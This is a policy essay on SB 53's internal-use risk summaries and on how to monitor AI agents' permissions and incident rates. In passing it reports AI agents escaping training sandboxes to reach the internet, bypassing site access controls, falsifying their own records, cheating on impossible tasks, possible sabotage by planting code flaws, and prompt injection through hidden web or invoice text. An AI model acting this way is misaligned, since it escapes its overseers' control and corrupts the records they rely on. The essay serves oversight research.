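Section 22757.12(d) of SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires a large frontier developer to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its internal use of frontier models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives Cal OES in writing. The developer can file it through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

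The clause refers to "any" assessment, so it covers those a developer has made but neither requires an assessment nor sets a standard for one. A duty to assess can arise indirectly, because each large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches catastrophic risk from internal use, and then follow it. A company that promises a detailed quarterly assessment has to carry it out, but a company that promises to consider internal risks "where appropriate" could write a one-page memo and summarise it in a sentence.

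OpenAI, for example, could tell the state only that it had assessed catastrophic risk from internal use and judged it low. Or it could send three pages naming the models its staff were using, listing the systems those models could change, and describing what its monitoring had found. Both would apparently satisfy the clause, but only the longer version would help an official judge how serious the risk is.

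The definition of catastrophic risk gives developers more leeway over what they report. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's older Preparedness Framework may define the term differently. A developer could therefore argue that the clause doesn't cover an assessment made under its own definition. The argument would be strained where the two definitions overlap, but the public couldn't tell whether a company had relied on it.

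SB 53 also leaves "internal use" undefined. Elsewhere it lists the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model separately, so a developer could argue that training and testing are development, not use. On that reading, developers wouldn't have to send the state their assessments of some of their riskiest work, such as the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A broader reading seems closer to the law's purpose, since the clause would otherwise not cover the stage when models have the fewest safeguards.

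The schedule matters because internal access can change quickly. In August, OpenAI said it was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). By October, it had decided to stop giving frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026). If a developer chose to report yearly, the state might not learn of changes like these until long after they mattered.

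### Who can read the summaries

The emergency services office must restrict internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 lets the office share incident and whistleblower reports with other parts of government, but that permission doesn't cover the summaries. The office's annual report covers only critical safety incidents. Legislators may therefore never learn how many summaries the office received or whether they were getting shorter.

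None of the summaries filed so far appears to be public. A developer on the default schedule would have filed about three by the start of December 2026. At the August hearing on the Hugging Face incident, a state official didn't answer directly when asked whether any reports had come through the portal.

The full text could describe weaknesses that a company hasn't fixed, which is a good reason to keep it confidential. But it would be safe to publish how many developers filed, how often, and how many described a change in their models' access. SB 53 doesn't stop developers from publishing their own summaries with the sensitive passages removed. OpenAI has already published more about its internal controls than the clause would require it to tell the state.

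### New York, Illinois and the EU

Governor Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois adopted much of its text, so developers can probably expect similar duties for internal use in those states. The two states differ from California mainly in what officials or auditors can do about a summary that lacks detail.

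New York's new office has the power to add reporting requirements, so it could specify the minimum that reports on internal use must contain. California's emergency services office has no general authority to do this.

Yearly audits start in Illinois in 2028. If a developer promised to assess its internal AI use every quarter, an auditor should be able to find out whether it did. But if the promise was vague, the auditor will have little to report even if the company kept it.

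The EU's rules are poorly suited to internal use because the duties on general-purpose models apply mainly to models a company places on the market. A recital in the AI Act exempts models used for purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A developer could plausibly claim this exemption for a prototype that only helps its researchers, but less easily for a model that maintains the systems behind a public chatbot.

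For released models, OpenAI has committed to considering at least every six months whether to update the reports it writes under the EU's rules, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if new integrations increase the risk. California's clause has no equivalent to this second trigger, which is useful because a new integration often brings new permissions.

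### What developers disclose voluntarily

OpenAI's November document divides a model's life into three stages and describes the access it has at each.

| Stage | Access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers, with no internet connection during training | Sandboxes, virtual machines, network barriers and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet, Slack, OpenAI's source code and its internal infrastructure | Tests of the model's behaviour, filters against misuse, and monitoring |
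| External deployment | Varies with the product and the customer | Similar filters, outside testing of the most capable models, and investigations of suspicious accounts |

At OpenAI, a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI describes the move from research to internal deployment as a large change in risk, because the model can then affect the systems the company uses to develop and run its products. Before that move, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around restrictions, partly by replaying records of its employees' work with Codex. Employees who use Codex must generally turn on Auto-Review, which flags risky actions and sends them back to the user.

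This disclosure is valuable because it confirms that models that staff use can reach the company's own code and infrastructure. But the four kinds of access, as 日本時事新聞 reports them, are too broad to separate reading source code from changing it, or reading Slack from posting there. "Internal infrastructure" could mean a test server or the machines that run ChatGPT. The list also doesn't indicate how many agents have each kind of access.

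The document also describes an incident on September 20, when an agent in a training environment used a flaw in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started checking three minutes later. The company stopped the job two and a half hours after that, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

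OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide whether to give the order, which may have been the larger problem in September. OpenAI says it now also stops a job automatically if it detects that the model has reached the internet.

Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, even if it caused no harm. If people disagree, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides. The policy has led OpenAI to publish some embarrassing cases, including one in which a model in training got past the access controls on a government statistics site. But outsiders can't tell which proposals the group has rejected.

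Anthropic and Google DeepMind have addressed internal use mainly by describing how it could lead to harm. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which considered possibilities such as the model planting flaws in code or running unmonitored copies of itself inside the company. These documents imply access to company code and computing power, but neither lists permissions that a reader could compare from one quarter to the next.

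OpenAI has also started letting outside organisations evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first to do so. The arrangements include a secure workspace on site, conversations with employees, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. These assessors could check a claim about permissions against the actual settings, if their agreed scope includes it.

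### Proposals for fuller reporting

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The group's October framework would let the federal government see more of this work, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The framework came out while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

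Development of new models is a sensible place to start because a bad permission could do the most lasting damage there. But a company could explain how it uses AI without revealing anything about access. If a developer reported that models write 80% of its code, federal officials would learn about its productivity but not whether a model can deploy that code without a person's approval. A rule would have to require companies to disclose permissions specifically.

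In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Encode, called for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. They complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. They welcomed companies' recent voluntary transparency but wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

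#### Minimum contents

California could fix much of its clause with a short amendment. The amendment could require each summary to name the models in internal use, state which kinds of systems they can read and change, list the actions that need a person's approval, and describe any changes since the last summary. It could also make clear that training and testing count as internal use.

Companies should have to file even when they have made no assessment. At present, if a company sends nothing, the office can't easily tell whether the company had nothing to summarise or broke the law. A one-line statement that the company made no assessment that quarter would at least prompt an official to ask why.

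#### Audits that cover internal systems

Requiring minimum contents would make summaries more complete, but wouldn't ensure that they are accurate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to check developers' safety claims. The audits would cover the whole organisation, including internal deployment, because a model can cause harm even if the public never uses it.

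Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit. At level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At level 2, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company more broadly. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

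A developer might claim that no internal agent can change live systems without a person's approval. At level 1, an auditor might read the policy and test a copy of the agent supplied by the developer. At level 2, the auditor might also interview engineers and compare the policy with records of real changes. The auditor would need the highest level to be confident that the developer wasn't hiding a second group of agents with looser settings.

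For permissions, the timing of an audit may matter as much as its level. An audit of OpenAI's research network in early August would have described arrangements that the company was about to replace. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would periodically examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, do extra reviews after serious incidents, and use software to watch for changes in settings. Software monitoring suits permissions well because it can detect a new credential much sooner than a yearly audit can.

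An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final law doesn't require them. Illinois's audits will start in 2028.

### Trade secrets, security and burden

Developers can fairly object that a full account of internal use would reveal how they do research. A rival would like to know which unreleased model a company relies on and how many agents it assigns to a problem. This is a good argument against publishing everything, but a weaker one against telling a regulator or auditor. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. They suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive records on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. OpenAI has also shown that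 a developer can name the broad kinds of access its models have without revealing much of commercial value.

Security is the more serious objection. A list of every internal system that agents can reach, and the credentials they use, would greatly help an intruder. A state office holding such lists from all the leading developers would be an obvious target. But the state doesn't need that much detail. Its officials need to know that agents can change live code, but they don't need the name of the server. The company could keep the full inventory on its own systems and let an auditor inspect it there.

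Writing a better summary would probably take little extra work. SB 53's clause applies only to a few very large developers, and they should already have most of the facts. OpenAI says it monitors all internal use of its frontier models that involves tools. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A company that does this could write most of its quarterly summary from documents it already has.

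Audits would cost much more, and few people are qualified to do them yet. The drafters of California's abandoned audit rule chose 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. Brundage and colleagues also worry that expanding audits quickly could turn them into a box-ticking exercise. It would therefore make sense to require better summaries now and phase in audits, starting with the most advanced developers.

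Reporting may also make assessments less candid. If they might end up in lawsuits, lawyers may advise staff to write fewer assessments or use milder language. The current clause makes this worse, since a developer that assesses nothing has nothing to summarise. A fixed list of contents would reduce the advantage of not assessing, because the developer would have to report the same facts to the state either way.

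### Could whistleblowers expose a false or empty summary?

Employees are often the only people who could compare a confidential summary with what the company's agents can do. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This group probably includes many of the people who write the assessments, but it may not include an infrastructure engineer who discovers that agents have administrator access they shouldn't have. An engineer who isn't covered would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

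A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

These rules work better against false summaries than uninformative ones. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If a developer told the state that its internal agents can't access the systems that train its next model, an employee who knew that they can would have a good case for reporting a violation, and the attorney general could sue for a penalty.

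If the developer instead sends two accurate but uninformative sentences, it may not have broken any rule. The employee could still point to a promise in the developer's published framework that it failed to keep, or argue that the danger is specific and substantial. But if the developer makes only vague promises, employees have fewer violations to report.

The protections against retaliation are fairly strong. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Courts can order temporary relief while a case continues and award legal fees to an employee who wins. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors and officers each quarter.

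Starting in 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and governor an anonymised annual report on what covered employees disclosed. Lawmakers may therefore learn more about complaints about internal use than about the summaries.

Employees can challenge a summary only if they know what is in it, and SB 53 doesn't require companies to show it to them. California could require developers to give each summary to the covered employees whose work it describes. They would quickly notice if it replaced a long list of concerns with a brief reassurance.

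## What would a workable monitoring regime track?

A workable regime would track ten facts about each agent, but outsiders would see most of them only as totals. Deployers would keep the full records. Regulators would receive individual entries for the few agents able to do serious damage, and the public would get statistics on how often agents have each kind of access. Without those statistics, nobody can tell whether a given number of incidents is high or low.

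No published proposal sets out this whole scheme. Most of the fields below come from research on incident reporting. The division between deployers, regulators and the public draws on arguments both for and against disclosure.

### Ten fields for each agent

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a company should record when someone attacks its agent. The list includes the agent's identity, its tools, the login tokens it used, and the chain of people and agents that delegated the task. It covers the agent's tools and autonomy both as designed and as used during the incident. The two can differ a lot, much as Android apps often request more permissions than they use.

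*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also proposes that developers record how the agent got access to each tool. A user or the developer may have supplied the credential, or the agent may have created its own account.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues against giving each agent a single autonomy level, because the same agent can perform both trivial and consequential actions. It proposes separate entries for reading, reversible local edits, messages to outsiders, payments, actions that involve someone's identity, and hard-to-reverse changes. It also recommends that permissions specify the people they affect. For example, access to a shared calendar shouldn't imply authority to cancel a colleague's meeting.

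| Field | Who holds the data | How someone could check it | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable party | Deployer | Contact the named person and ask them to confirm | Deployer; regulator for high-consequence agents |
| Systems reachable | Deployer, with each service holding a part | Search for credentials and test them from the agent's account | Full list with the deployer; broad categories to the regulator |
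| Read or write access | Each service | Try to change a dummy record | Deployer; totals to the public |
| Spending limit | Deployer, and the bank or shop that enforces it | Attempt a test payment above the limit | Deployer; a range to the regulator |
| Reversibility | Each service | Make a change and try to restore the original | Deployer; product defaults to the public |
| Approval rule | Deployer and developer | Compare the setting with logged approvals | Deployer; totals to the public |
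| Duration | Whoever issued the credential | Look up its expiry date and try it afterwards | Deployer |
| Power to delegate | Deployer and developer | Have the agent start a helper and see what the helper can do | Deployer; regulator for high-consequence agents |
| Logging | Deployer or developer | Perform a known action and look for it in the log | Logs with the deployer or developer; extracts to investigators |
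| Stop control | Deployer and developer | Run a timed drill | Drill results to the regulator; product features to the public |

The spending limit needs one entry for the limit in the agent's own settings and another for the most that banks and suppliers would let it spend. For the building firm's purchasing agent, those were $5,000 and $40,000.

Reversibility is the hardest field to fill in because it depends on timing as well as the system. For example, a firm can cancel an order for bricks only until the lorry leaves. Reversibility is still worth recording because the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared about whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened, as well as whether the agent was allowed to take it.

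The main question about logs is how long to keep them. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the EU AI Act's six-month minimum may run out before anyone notices an attack planted in small steps. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer for agents with riskier access, such as those that can make purchases from a user's accounts. A stop control should also preserve evidence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends revoking the agent's credentials while saving its session state for investigators.

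Some of this information is available only from users. A developer may not know which accounts a user has connected or what software is on their computer. Ezell and colleagues suggest asking users to share such details voluntarily, as many software companies do after a crash.

### Why incident counts need exposure

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates harm and exposure separately to tell whether AI systems have become more dangerous or just more common.

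Suppose two agents can both change files without asking anyone. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 4 | 2 |
| Sessions with unsupervised write access | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| **Incidents per 100,000 sessions** | **2** | **10** |
| Changes per session | 50 | 500 |
| **Incidents per million changes** | **0.4** | **0.2** |

Agent A caused twice as many incidents as Agent B but ran ten times as many sessions, so B's rate per session is five times as high. However, six incidents are too few to establish that B's underlying rate is higher. If both agents had the same underlying rate, B would still cause two or more of the six incidents about 10% of the time.

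The choice of unit can also reverse the ranking. B does far more work in each session, so its rate per change is half of A's. The right denominator depends on the concern. The number of edits is probably right for botched edits, while for leaked data a better one would be the number of sessions in which the agent could both read confidential data and send it outside.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend fixing the question in advance so that analysts can't choose a flattering version afterwards. The question should name who or what is at risk, the opportunity for harm, the event to count and the period. For email agents, it might ask how many sessions each quarter include a message sent to the wrong person, counting only sessions in which the agent can send messages without approval.

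Public incident records are not enough to answer questions like this. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of agent-related events, including attacks, accidents and researchers' demonstrations. Among the cases where a generative AI system acted, 54% of those with fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% of those with agents that needed approval. This difference isn't strong evidence for approval rules, because the approval group contains only two records from real-world attacks or accidental failures. The rest are vulnerabilities and demonstrations that researchers reported, which rarely involve a victim. It is also unknown how many agents of each kind were running.

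Kumar and colleagues also had a field for the agent's tool privileges, but they left it out of their analysis because so few sources included this information.

Self-driving cars have the same problem, even though they have an obvious unit of exposure, the mile. California made companies report their test mileage and each disengagement of the automated system. The companies tested different vehicles on different roads, so the figures don't show whose cars were safer. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these reports with a study of 7.14 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars. Waymo's own mileage data made a proper crash rate possible, but Waymo had an interest in the result. Anthropic and OpenAI would be in the same position if they reported on their agents, so they would need to publish their methods and let someone else check the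 data.

Without company data, researchers have to use stand-ins for how much an AI system is used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses miles driven for self-driving cars, but for deepfakes it has to rely on the software's GitHub stars. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the most direct way to get real usage figures is to work with the organisations that deploy the systems.

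### What a clean record can show

If an agent causes incidents at a true rate of *p* per opportunity, the probability that it causes none in *n* independent opportunities is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When an agent has caused none, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

An agent with 300,000 clean sessions therefore probably has a rate below 1 in 100,000. This assumes that monitoring catches every incident. If it catches only a fraction *d*, the bound rises to about 3/(*nd*). With *d* at 10%, 300,000 clean sessions show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. If nobody monitors the agent, *d* is zero and a clean record sets no limit on the rate.

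Companies rarely know *d*. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Presumably both missed some others. A company could estimate *d* by staging harmless incidents and counting how many its monitors catch. Real incidents may be harder to spot, though, especially if agents falsify their own records, as some of OpenAI's did.

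#### When many copies share one fault

The formula also assumes that sessions are independent, but sessions at the same company, with the same settings and the same model, tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians make a rough correction for this by dividing *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of sessions in each group and *ρ* measures how alike they are. If the 300,000 sessions came from 300 companies with 1,000 sessions each, and *ρ* were only 0.01, they would count as about 27,000 independent sessions, and the upper bound would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 9,000.

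Kumar and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. In their main group of 336 records, 24% involved real harm, with a 95% interval of 20–29%. The interval widened to 15–38% when they accounted for many records coming from the same websites.

No correction works if every copy has the same fault and nothing has triggered it yet. For example, a certain phrase on a web page might make a model forward its user's passwords. A million clean sessions before any attacker discovered the phrase would not reveal the fault. Once someone discovered it, thousands of agents could fail on the same afternoon.

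Updates can also introduce a fault everywhere at once. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and Ezell and colleagues note that the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI. The previous version's record would have been little help in predicting the fault. A monitoring regime should therefore break down exposure figures by model version and restart the count, at least in part, after a major update.

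Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether a fault that harms people across many deployments counts as one incident or many. Reporting both the number of faults and the number of affected deployments would avoid the choice. Both numbers matter because one fault that affects 4,000 deployments calls for a different response from 4,000 unrelated mistakes.

#### Low stakes and high stakes

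An agent's clean record with calendars is weak evidence of how it will behave with a company's bank account. Lin and colleagues note that, in general, a safety record applies only to the conditions that produced it. For agents, at least three of those conditions change as the stakes rise.

Attackers have much more reason to target an agent that can transfer money than one that can only reschedule meetings. The agent will also encounter different opportunities to misbehave and different obstacles, such as the impossible tasks that led some of OpenAI's agents to look for ways to cheat. People may also supervise an agent less closely once they have come to trust it on easier jobs.

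The acceptable error rate also falls as the stakes rise. One mistake in 100,000 may be fine for calendar entries. A bank would need about 30 million independent payments without an error to show that its agent sends fewer than 1 in 10 million to the wrong account, and it would have to let the agent make those payments before it had the evidence. Simulated payments and payments that a person checks can supply some of the evidence. But the bank would still have to raise the agent's limit in small steps, because the agent's record at one limit doesn't fully show how it will perform at the next.

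### Aviation's confidential reports

In 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain near Washington. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA (2021) explains that United's pilots had reported the incident to their company, but there was no way to warn other airlines. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, United had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, which didn't know what to do with the information.

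The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 but received no reports in the first six months. The pilots' union said the regulator couldn't be the one to receive them, so in 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* describes NASA as an honest broker because it had no power to punish anyone.

The FAA's waiver of penalties for unintentional violations doesn't cover crimes or accidents, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. To qualify, a pilot must have had no violations in the previous five years and must file a report within ten days. Two analysts screen each report and may phone the pilot for details. NASA then removes everything that could identify the pilot and destroys the original.

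ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023. Since 1976, it has sent out 7,436 safety alerts about problems such as confusing runway markings, or about one for every 278 reports received in that time. NASA can't order anyone to fix these problems, but it can make sure the people responsible know about them.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely adopted system for reporting near misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites ASRS as an example of confidential reporting, and *Beyond Training* (2026) draws the lesson that AI incident reporting should be separate from liability. A similar system for AI agents could accept reports from engineers, administrators and ordinary users. An administrator who discovered that an agent had been able to delete customer records for a month could report it without fear of a fine, and other companies using the same product could then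 check their settings. NIST would be a better recipient than a state attorney general because it writes standards and doesn't prosecute.

The comparison is imperfect because ASRS protects individual pilots, who could die in the crash that a report might prevent, while a company's motives are more mixed. The case for protecting an employee who reports a near miss is therefore stronger than the case for protecting the company.

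#### Why near-miss reports can't supply rates

ASRS data don't measure how safe flying is. The FAA warns that they should generally not be used to determine trends, because reporting is voluntary and most reports are unverified. NASA's count of reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet, so the drop doesn't show that flying became safer.

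NASA tried to fill this gap with a separate survey, the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service. Researchers designed it to produce statistically reliable estimates of risks and trends, according to *Aviation Safety* (2009), a report by Congress's watchdog, the GAO. They surveyed more than 29,000 pilots between 2001 and 2004. But the National Research Council concluded that design flaws made the data unsuitable for measuring rates or trends, according to Wood's *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (2009).

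Privacy made matters worse because NASA had promised the pilots confidentiality and apparently hadn't planned for a public release. When it had to publish the data, it first left out how many flights each pilot had made. The National Academies' *The Redacted Data and Their Limitations* explains that this was the right measure of exposure for several kinds of event, so researchers couldn't calculate the rates of those events. A later release gave the number of flights in broad ranges but put each type of event in a separate file, so researchers could no longer spot a pilot whose answers were implausible throughout.

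The National Academies committee thought NASA could easily have published more exposure totals, such as flights by type of pilot, without identifying anyone. NASA needed to plan these totals before collecting the data. A monitoring regime for agents should likewise decide at the start which totals it will publish, such as sessions by type of access and approval rule, and then promise confidentiality for everything else.

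### Three ways to collect the data

| Design | What it would show | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full per-agent reporting | Any agent's recorded permissions | Unrecorded access, and changes since the last update | Huge volume and a dangerous central database |
| Sampled or aggregated statistics | How common each kind of access is, and incident rates | Rare, dangerous deployments | Modest, but developers must share data |
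| Tiers based on access | The agents most able to cause serious harm | Agents just below the threshold | Setting and policing the threshold |

**Full reporting** would require every deployer to file all ten fields for every agent. After an incident, a regulator could look up the agent immediately. But if there were a million agents and each form took 20 minutes, deployers would spend about 333,000 hours on the first round, roughly a year's work for 190 people, and many entries would soon be out of date.

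*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the periodic reports companies can file under the EU's AI Act may not let regulators monitor agents effectively. It says ongoing visibility into how agents behave would be better, which live access to company systems could provide. It also says better rules won't help unless regulators have enough staff and technical tools.

**Aggregated statistics** take much less work. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists figures that governments could start requesting from AI companies, including use by sector, the degree of tool use and the number of requests that companies decline as misuse. Application developers would usually supply the figures on tool use, since they can see how people use the product. For agents, governments could also request the number of sessions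 in each class of access, with and without human approval.

Governments already collect similar data from other industries. Britain's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated figures from payment companies, and a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer surveys. Stein and colleagues see voluntary requests as more flexible, but the companies that cooperate may differ from those that don't. Compulsory requests avoid this problem if officials know enough to ask for the right data.

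A random sample of 1,000 deployers would be enough to estimate, to within about three percentage points, what share let agents spend money. But it would usually miss rare dangers. If one deployer in 10,000 had given an agent unsupervised control of something critical, the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

**Tiers** would put the effort where a single failure could do the most harm. Most agents would appear only in their deployer's inventory. A deployer would have to file an individual entry if an agent could do any of the following without a person's approval:

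- move more than a set amount of money;
- change systems that many people rely on, such as a hospital's records;
- alter the code or data used to train or control other AI models;
- give other agents any of these powers.

If 1% of the million agents met one of these tests, the first round of forms would take about 3,300 hours instead of 333,000. The tests are a suggestion, not existing law, but they follow the same principle as Ezell and colleagues' proposal to keep logs longer when an agent has risky access.

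The tiers have an obvious weakness because deployers often don't know everything their agents can reach. The regime therefore needs random checks on agents below the threshold, in which a tester looks for credentials and tries them. Without these checks, it would track only the agents that companies already recognise as dangerous.

Tiers and aggregated statistics work best together. A regulator would use top-tier entries to decide which deployments to examine, and the statistics to interpret incidents relative to exposure. Confidential near-miss reports would reveal routes to harm that neither was designed to capture, and might show that a threshold was in the wrong place. Full per-agent reporting to a government adds little, because an investigator can still demand the deployer's inventory after something goes wrong.

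### Privacy, cost, gaming and attackers

A list of the accounts an agent can reach reveals a lot about its user, so individuals should not have to file anything about their personal agents. The developer can include those agents in its totals. Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports contain redacted logs, while the developer keeps complete ones for a limited time in case an investigator needs them. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, and investigators would have to accept the missing logs or limit who qualifies for these agreements.

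Totals can identify people too. If only one hospital in a region lets an agent change prescriptions, a regional count of one identifies that hospital. Statisticians usually withhold such small counts, but the rarest kinds of access are often the most important. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend categories broad enough that each contains several reports. For very rare access, a national figure published after a year's delay may be the best the public can get.

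Stein and colleagues ask who should pay for monitoring, and note that it can be of poor quality when industry funds it. Charging large developers a fee and having the regulator choose the auditors would reduce that problem. Deployers would pay to keep inventories, which they need anyway to shut off a misbehaving agent.

#### How companies could game the numbers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. The incentive not to look for incidents would therefore distort statistics as well as individual reports. A regulator should also ask for the results of staged incidents, so that a low count caused by poor monitoring isn't mistaken for good behaviour.

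A company could also lower its rate by padding its session count with trivial sessions. If agent A's developer ran 800,000 extra sessions in which the agent wrote one line to a scratch file, its rate would fall from 2 per 100,000 to 0.4 without anyone becoming safer. Counting only sessions with access to something valuable would prevent the crudest padding, and an auditor could read a random sample of sessions to catch the rest.

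Deployers could avoid the top tier by dividing one powerful agent into ten weaker ones. The threshold should therefore apply collectively to all agents that work on the same task or answer to the same person. A firm that gives ten agents $1,000 each has still put $10,000 at risk, especially if they all run on the same model and share its faults.

#### A map for attackers

If a public database showed which firms' agents make payments unsupervised, criminals could send those firms invoices containing hidden instructions.

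Overall figures are much safer to publish, for example that 12% of a product's users let it spend money without asking. The regulator's database could leave out account and credential details, but thieves who broke into it would still get a list of attractive targets.

The reports can also leak confidential information. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who causes an incident in the hope that the victim's mandatory report will reveal trade secrets. They also warn that someone could submit carefully chosen reports and use the published totals to learn about a competitor. If a regulator announced 12 incidents in a small category, a company that had filed 11 of them would know that a rival had filed the other. Checking who is filing and publishing only rounded totals would make such inferences much harder.
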